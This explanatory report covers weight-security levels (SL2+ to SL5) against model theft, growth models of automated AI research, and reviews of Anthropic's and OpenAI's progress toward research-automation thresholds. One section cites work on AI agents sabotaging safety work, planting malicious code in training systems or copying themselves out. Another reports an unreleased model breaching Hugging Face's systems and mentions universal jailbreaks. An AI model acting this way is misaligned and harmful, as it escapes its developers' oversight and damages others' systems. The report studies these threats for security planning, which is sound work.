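Events in 2026 gave more reason to worry about models that can help with hacking. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that one of its models had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) names the model as Astra and reports that a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders had not adapted in time to prevent that breach, but one case is not enough to judge how well they will adapt over several years.

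Google DeepMind also has only one threshold for hacking, so it recommends SL2+ both for a model that just crosses it and for one far beyond it, unless it revises its view of the risk. The argument that defences may adapt is weaker for the more capable model.

It's less clear why defence would fail against a thief with an automated researcher. The developer would still have its own copy of the model, a head start and quite possibly more chips. It could put thousands of automated researchers to work on defences, which might work as well as using a hacking model to fix software.

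The best reply is that the thief chooses where to attack. Defenders would have to protect against every dangerous capability a better model might bring, while the thief needs only one for which attack is much easier than defence. Biology may already be such a case, since a developer can have the most capable model in the world and still be unable to vaccinate everyone in a month.

Nobody knows whether this reply is right, because it depends on capabilities that don't yet exist. Google DeepMind says a theft could be catastrophic "if there is no effective way of defending" against rapidly improving AI in hostile hands. It recommends SL4 as a precaution and does not claim to have shown that no such defence exists.

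### Who would steal the model, and who could use it

In its framework's rationale for SL4, Google DeepMind refers to "threat actors" in general and never mentions states. It does mention states in its rationale for hacking models, for which it recommends only SL2+, so a state's interest is not enough by itself to justify SL4. Anthropic's recommendation, however, explicitly covers state-backed thieves.

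There is good reason to expect the most capable thieves to target models that can automate AI research, because few others have the computing power to exploit them. Someone could ask a stolen model about pathogens using a fairly modest number of chips, but using an automated researcher to build much better models would probably take a large data centre. Few criminals have one, but leading states, which are the most capable thieves, have one or could get access to one.

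For biological weapons, Google DeepMind assumes the reverse, that the people who would benefit most could not steal the model. This argument is weaker because stolen weights can spread to people who could not have stolen them. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or an angry employee could publish them online, and terrorists with no hacking skills could then get a copy. The company does mention leaks as a danger in the same entry, and the measures it added in SL2+ should make some of these thefts harder.

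In May 2025, Anthropic had a different reason for limiting its security against insiders. At that level, the biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought people were more likely to get that kind of access through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards generally, than through theft. Protecting the weights better does little to reduce the danger if jailbreaking is easier. Still, a developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but can't do anything about a published copy of the weights.

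### How much cost is justified

Google DeepMind says in its framework that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation", but it gives no formula or figures for this balance. A reader can accept every factual claim about automated research and still disagree with the company about how much research speed to give up.

Developers do sometimes accept large costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. OpenAI introduced it during a year of worries about hacking, so developers evidently accept substantial costs for risks other than automated AI research. However, the figure covers only monitoring, and we can't infer from it how much it would cost to protect weights from a state.

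Security against theft also deals with only some of the dangers of automated research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes several that could arise inside the developer, such as AI agents sabotaging safety work or planting malicious software in the systems that train later models. Agents might do this because their own goals are misaligned or because a rogue employee told them to. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) likewise lists the risk of models acting without direction after a company has built them into its development process. Weight security would help if a model tried to copy itself out, but not if it did its damage from inside. These dangers are good reasons to be careful with automated researchers, but only the harm from a stolen copy can justify protection against theft.

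### A worked example

A simple calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. A higher security level is worth buying if

fall in the probability of theft × harm from a theft > added cost

The figures in this example are invented. Two models could each cause $50 billion of harm if they were stolen and nobody defended against them. The first is a hacking model, and defenders would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, leaving $5 billion. The second automates AI research, and because there is no defence against it, the full $50 billion of harm remains. Each model's chance of being stolen is 40 per cent at SL2+, 30 per cent at SL3, 10 per cent at SL4 and 2 per cent at SL5.

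| Step up | Fall in theft probability | Added cost | Harm avoided, hacking model | Harm avoided, research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2+ to SL3 | 10 points | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| SL3 to SL4 | 20 points | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| SL4 to SL5 | 8 points | $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |

No step is worthwhile for the hacking model, so it should stay at SL2+. The first two steps are worthwhile for the research model but the third is not, so it should have SL4. Google DeepMind also recommends these levels.

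The two models differ only in how much harm defenders can prevent. If defenders could stop only half the harm from the hacking model, a theft would cost $25 billion. SL4 would then avoid $5 billion in harm (0.2 × $25 billion) at a cost of $4 billion, so the hacking model should have SL4 too. With these numbers, SL2+ is the right level for the hacking model only if defenders prevent more than 80 per cent of the harm.

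The size of the harm also matters. If theft of the research model would do $500 billion of harm, even SL5 is worth buying, because it avoids $40 billion of harm at a cost of $20 billion. If a thief could do little with the weights alone and the harm were only $5 billion, the research model should stay at SL2+, like the hacking model. People who have thought carefully about automated research could easily disagree about the size of the harm by a factor of 100, but they are less likely to disagree that much about the cost of security.

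If SL4 reduced the chance of theft by only 5 percentage points instead of 20, it would avoid an expected $2.5 billion of harm, which is less than its $4 billion cost.

The calculation treats the loss of human control over AI as a sum of money, which many people would reject. It also adds up everyone's costs, although the developer pays for the security and other people would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

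### Should the level be SL5?

The argument for going above SL3 also seems to support going above SL4. It depends on states badly wanting an automated researcher, and if they do, some would make stealing it a top priority. SL4 is meant to protect against those states' routine operations, while SL5 is meant to protect against their top-priority ones.

The companies have some possible answers. Google DeepMind's levels are minimums, so they allow for security above SL4, and Anthropic's rule of matching security to the strongest plausible thief could require it. A state with good AI laboratories of its own might also gain too little from stealing a model to make the theft a top priority. And since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, a company might reasonably recommend the highest level that looked possible. That would be a practical reason to stop at SL4, but it would not mean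 that SL4 is enough.

Two participants in an online forum argued about this while discussing what laboratories should do once AI makes their research ten times faster. The first wanted laboratories to protect the weights to SL5 at that point, and soon afterwards to apply the same standard to protecting algorithmic insights and preventing unauthorised use of the model on their own computers. A foreign government with hidden access to those computers, for instance, could use the model for weapons research without copying the weights. He thought laboratories were not on track to reach this level of security and expected a rush to catch up.

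He said "ten times faster" could mean that AI makes software progress itself ten times faster, or only that it does the equivalent of ten times as much research labour. In the second case, progress could speed up much less because researchers might still be waiting for chips. He granted that security against states might then not be the most important concern, but he still wanted SL5. When pressed, he defined his goal as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that one of China's top three cyber operations of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years.

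The second participant, who had worked in formal security, did not believe anyone could achieve this for a file in regular use. He thought RAND's measures left out several standard spying techniques. He also doubted any company would accept the network isolation and supply-chain controls SL5 calls for. In his experience, organisations that heard what real security required would refuse, install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

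When asked for a better plan, he said he had no good answer but leaned towards limiting the damage after a theft. He argued that security strong enough to prevent theft would more or less shut a laboratory down and leave the lead to whoever didn't adopt it. He wasn't hopeful about his own plan either, because companies would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

For the invented research model, whether SL4 is worth its cost depends on who is right. Suppose a state makes the theft a top priority, so that its chance of success is 90 per cent at SL3 and 85 per cent at SL4. SL4 would then cost $4 billion and avoid only $2.5 billion of expected harm.

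- **If SL5 works fairly well** and reduces the chance of theft to 25 per cent, going from SL3 to SL5 avoids 0.65 × $50 billion = $32.5 billion, for $24 billion. The developer should aim for SL5.
- **If SL5 works badly** and reduces it only to 60 per cent, the same step avoids $15 billion for $24 billion. The developer should stay at SL3 and put the money into limiting the damage.

SL4 is not the best choice in either case, though it was in the earlier table, where the thieves' chances fell steeply between SL3 and SL4. They might fall that way if states treated the model as a routine target. So a company that recommends SL4 as a final goal is implicitly assuming that states won't want the model very much, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for protecting it so heavily.

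SL4 makes more sense as a stage on the way to SL5. RAND's lists are cumulative, so a laboratory has to put the SL4 measures in place to reach SL5. Google DeepMind's automation threshold also falls well short of a tenfold speed-up, since a model meets it by doing a team's work at about what the team costs. A state might not make stealing that model a top priority, but it might do so for a successor that is much cheaper to run. The successor would probably sit on the same systems, and an intelligence agency that had got into them early could wait for it.

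For this reason, a laboratory would need to prepare for SL5 well before it had a model that clearly required it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's policy, calls for "SL5 optionality", meaning that the company should have a plan for moving to SL5 and be able to do so if it has to. The commentary also calls on OpenAI to say which attackers it intends to resist and which it does not. If every developer did that, outsiders could tell whether a company recommends SL4 because it thinks SL4 would keep the model safe or because it doesn't know how to do better.

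## How much could automated research speed up AI progress?

The forum participants who disagreed about SL5 were imagining laboratories where AI had made research ten times faster. Estimates of whether that could happen come mostly from economic models fitted to the recent history of AI. Economists largely agree on how automated research would speed up AI progress, but not on whether the speed-up would sustain itself or fade.

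### The software feedback loop

Suppose a laboratory has a model that can do its researchers' work, and a fixed stock of chips to run it on.

1. The laboratory runs 1,000 copies of the model as researchers.
2. The copies find a way to get the same performance from half the computation.
3. The laboratory adopts the method, so the same chips can now run 2,000 copies.
4. The 2,000 copies look for the next improvement.

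The laboratory could also use the saving to train a smarter model instead of running more copies. Either way, it gains research capacity without buying more chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls this a software feedback loop, where "software" includes better algorithms, better data and refinements made after the main training run.

AI could also help design and build better chips, but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, while a laboratory can use better software almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark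 of Anthropic.

The loop could fail at step 4. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next halving will probably take more work than the last. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has required far more researchers over time. The software loop differs from these fields because each improvement also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. Progress will speed up if that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

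### The growth model

Economists express this with a short equation:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is software efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. By one measure, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less time in 2026, so A had grown 700-fold.
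- **R** is research input, the combined effort of people, AI systems and experiments.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra research helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice the research doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other, λ is below 1.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces.
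- **c** is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling A doubles the number of copies the laboratory can run. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds up. Progress slows when r is below 1 and stays steady when r is exactly 1.

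The value of r affects whether each doubling of A takes more or less time than the last. In an example where λ = 1 and the first doubling takes three months, r = 1.2 gives a β of about 0.83. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long, or 2.7 months. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 3.6 months.

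| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 3 months | 2.7 months |
| Third doubling | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 3 months | 1.9 months |
| Growth in A after one year | about 10-fold | 16-fold | about 31-fold |
| Growth in A after two years | about 40-fold | 256-fold | about 240,000-fold |

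The three cases look fairly similar for the first half-year but very different after two years. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all of them together take only 27.5 months, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. That can't happen, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. At some point r would have to fall, and it is unclear how far software could improve before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the same loop with computing power held fixed, and treats the distance to the limit on efficiency as a separate unknown.

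The value of λ still matters once r is known. With r = 1.2 but λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last instead of 0.89, so progress still accelerates, but much more slowly.

### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to doubling the rate of AI progress. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a company that, in an ordinary year, triples the computing power it uses and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Combined, these gains increase effective compute 9-fold, so two years of such progress in one year would increase it about 81-fold (9 × 9).

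If AI doubled every researcher's productivity, it would double only the growth rate of software, even if researchers' work were the only research input and λ were 1. Algorithms would then become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient in a year. The supply of chips would still only triple, so effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half years' progress in one year. Two years' progress, or 81-fold growth, with the same chips would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which means software progress at three times its usual speed.

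With λ = 0.5, doubling productivity would raise the growth rate of software by only about 41 per cent. Algorithms would become about 4.7 times as efficient, and effective compute would grow about 14-fold, equivalent to 1.2 years' progress. The gain would also fade if productivity rose no further, because improvements would keep getting harder to find.

### Estimates of r

Economists estimate r from the history of AI research. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research input must have just offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, that means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so:

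r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input has tripled each year, because staff at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also list several estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and dividing the logarithm of each by the logarithm of 3 gives very different values of r.

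| Part of model development | Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research input triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, at small scale | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Main training run, at frontier scale | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Main training run, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3x | 1.0 |
| All of development, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All of development, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

Even with the same assumption about research input, these figures imply outcomes ranging from a feedback loop that quickly dies out to one that accelerates sharply. That assumption is also poorly supported, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and headcounts don't show how many of the staff do research.

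Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). But the ranges around those estimates extend below 1, and Ho and Whitfill call their measures of research input and output "very imperfect". They conclude only that an explosion is hard to rule out.

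Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. However, their paper and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so the two should not count as separate evidence about r. A LessWrong commenter on the latter worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence, and complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. Still, people who expect no acceleration are also guessing about r, and a guess is easier to criticise when it is made explicit.

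### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a month could still run only 100 after replacing 1,000 human researchers with a million AI researchers.

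A fixed number of experiments could stop the loop even if r is above 1. Suppose research labour and experiments count equally, so that R is the square root of labour times experiments. If labour grows in proportion to A while the number of experiments doesn't grow, R grows only with the square root of A. Progress then speeds up only if r is above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

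One reply from people who expect an explosion is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a training run needs half the computation, the same chips can do 200 experiments instead of 100. Labour and experiments then both grow with A, and the threshold for an explosion falls back to r = 1.

This reply works only if researchers can keep learning from small experiments. If they have to test each idea at close to the scale of the largest models, the larger tests will use up the saving. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the biggest training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments need this. Researchers may learn little from small tests about how a method works at a large scale, but they already extrapolate successfully from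 very small ones and could get better at it with further research.

Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, and better judgement raised that to one in two, the same chips would produce five times as many improvements. Even perfect judgement would produce only ten times as many, so any further gain would have to come from larger improvements.

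Finally, a company with better models can earn or raise more money and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this financial loop along with loops between different fields of research, and finds that together they can offset diminishing returns. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of chips, but it abandons the claim that software alone would be enough, and progress that depends on buying more chips would be much slower.

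There is also some evidence that software progress has depended on hardware. The research behind the small-scale and frontier-scale figures in the table of estimates found that efficiency improved faster in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which a laboratory's capabilities equal its training computation multiplied by either A, the quality of its algorithms, or the training computation, whichever is smaller. Once A exceeds the training computation, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

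They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories expected to have more chips each year, so they looked for methods that would help at larger scales. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories might look for and find different methods.

There is little direct evidence on how far labour can replace experiments. One attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A much cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

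### Time, data and the parts that AI improves least

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the worked example at r = 1.2, the second doubling already takes less than three months, so the laboratory could not get each doubling by training a new model from scratch. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capabilities can shoot towards infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If that time has a fixed minimum, even rapidly growing improvements will not cause such a runaway, though they could still produce enormous growth. The result therefore rules out the most extreme curve but doesn't help much in predicting the next two years.

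Laboratories can partly avoid the wait for a new training run by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. They can also shorten that run by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

AI may also improve some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast only until the other process accounts for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

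*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. It cites several well-known researchers who think AI's contributions so far have been low-hanging fruit. If they are right, a fast start would be weak evidence of how long the progress will last.

Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can instead practise on problems whose answers a computer can check immediately. AI research has many such tasks, more than biology does.

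Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked skills than across all skills. This again suggests that a thief would benefit in hacking sooner than in biology. But a narrow acceleration could spread to other skills. For instance, a system trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

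### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The test of r > 1 assumes that AI already does all the research. Today it does only some of it, so doubling A increases research input by less than double. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by splitting the loop into three links. Progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips if:

r × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

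They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They take r to be 1. Historical data suggest that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows 2.7-fold (the base of natural logarithms). The remaining link must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

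The economists compare two of Anthropic's models to see how far the laboratories are from a self-sustaining loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is less than the 15 per cent needed for the loop to sustain itself, so the economists conclude that it was not doing so over this period.

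They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and labour is only part of what goes into research. Both points suggest that the true value is below 9 per cent, which strengthens their conclusion. Two other assumptions could reverse it:

- **The value of r.** At r = 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the bar falls from 15 per cent to about 8. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as the highest estimate has it, the bar is about 7 per cent. In both cases, 9 per cent would be enough.
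- **The use of an average.** The gain per point has probably been rising, as the economists themselves say. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the bar.

The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what laboratories should measure than for settling whether an acceleration has begun. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

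Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

### How large the speed-up could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes three months, as in the earlier example, the growth rate would take about 25 months to increase tenfold if r were 1.2, but about 10 months if r were 1.9.

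The number of automated researchers would not be the main constraint. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models, a single leading developer has enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. With λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make research about 32 times faster at first, and a shortage of experiments could greatly reduce that speedup.

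In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Most of the automation that laboratories now report happened after the survey, so the same people might well give higher figures today.

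A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could matter for security even if it fizzles out. Ord counts this as one possible outcome, along with a true explosion and a lasting but limited increase in speed. Software efficiency usually triples each year, so it doubles about every 7.6 months, and six doublings take about 45 months. In the example with r = 0.8, the first six doublings take only 29 months, even though each takes longer than the last. Society would then have about 16 months less to prepare for what the resulting models could do.

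That saving comes entirely from assuming that the first doubling takes three months. If it took seven, the second would take more than eight, and progress would be slower than usual by then. For the first few years, the size of the initial jump can therefore matter as much as whether r is above or below 1. The size of that jump depends on how many chips the holder of the model has, and a thief may have far fewer than the developer.

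## How close are current systems to the thresholds?

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached its threshold for AI research capability. Within three months, it told prospective investors that its models might soon reach that threshold, and METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI reports that its AI agents complete nearly half of short research tasks on their own, though people still supply most of the main ideas. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

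### Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic concluded from five pieces of evidence that the model was far from able to automate all of the company's AI research, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
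| First internal suite: improve machine learning code and train small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal suite: scaled-down versions of staff research projects | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought that better tools would probably let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
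| Pace of improvement across Anthropic's models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The first internal suite was no longer much use because scores were already too close to the maximum to measure further improvement. On the second, the model scored too high for Anthropic to rule out that it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion largely on the survey. Staff said the model could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent.

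METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. METR thought the survey was too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR accepted the "very low" rating mainly because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. In an updated version of the review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR repeated that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

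Earlier in February, under its old policy, Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it adopted the rewritten policy, which has no such threshold. The change made little immediate difference to security, because AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 protection and Opus 4.6 already had it. But it removed a warning level when the company's models were getting close to it.

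Anthropic's second risk report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. It revealed Model 2, which was more capable than any model the company had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

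*Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes CoBench, a new Anthropic test. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that arose inside Anthropic and have since been solved. Model 2 found the cause in 62.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.8 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

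These scores are hard to interpret. Diagnosing a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, and the 85 per cent mark is a judgement. Model 2 also looks like either a big or a small step towards replacing researchers, depending on the test. It beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead that thezvi estimates is about a month's progress.

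Anthropic concluded that its models could not replace all its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had sped up its progress but had not yet doubled the pace. One model, Mythos Preview, was several months ahead of the previous trend, but Anthropic did not believe AI's help with research had caused the jump. This time it rated the risk "low" and was less confident than in February.

thezvi found that rating reasonable for the moment, and praised Anthropic for disclosing so much. His complaint about security was that Model 2, possibly the best model in the world, still had only ASL-3 protection, which leaves attacks by states out of scope. That is consistent with Anthropic's policy, since the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but it means that everything depends on the judgement being right.

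He also expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. In July, Anthropic switched its baseline from an average to its fastest earlier rate of progress, which gives his prediction some support. The switch is reasonable, because one unusually productive year shouldn't trigger the threshold, but it probably also made the threshold harder to reach when the company's models were approaching it.

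### METR's study of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and data on training computation and staffing.

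The main finding was that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

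These numbers are close to Anthropic's threshold, but it is debatable which side they fall on. The threshold is progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would run at 1.18. AI would have sped it up by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 ÷ 1.36, or about 2.1, which is just above it.

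This calculation probably understates the current speed, because 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

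Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Companies list many unlikely events in these filings, so the warning is weaker than a forecast. Still, it suggests that Anthropic does not think the threshold is far away.

There are several reasons to doubt METR's figure. Lorica notes that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, the kind of work at which AI was already improving fastest.

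Outsiders can't do much to settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no serious bottleneck to continued acceleration, but thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy, and new steps to strengthen security.

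Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers at rival companies were sceptical, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The objections included the lack of empirical rigour and the possibility that rapidly growing spending on computing power explains the progress. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of the spending objection, because a company can also buy chips to run more experiments or more AI agents. Progress from extra experiments would not be due to AI, but running more agents is one way AI speeds up research, so a rise in spending doesn't by itself show that METR was wrong.

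### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

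The agents are much less reliable without human direction. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that their unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so the agents still fail at about two out of three of these longer tasks. If a project consisted of five of the shorter tasks in a row, and success on each were independent of the others, an agent with no one to correct its mistakes would complete all five only about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵).

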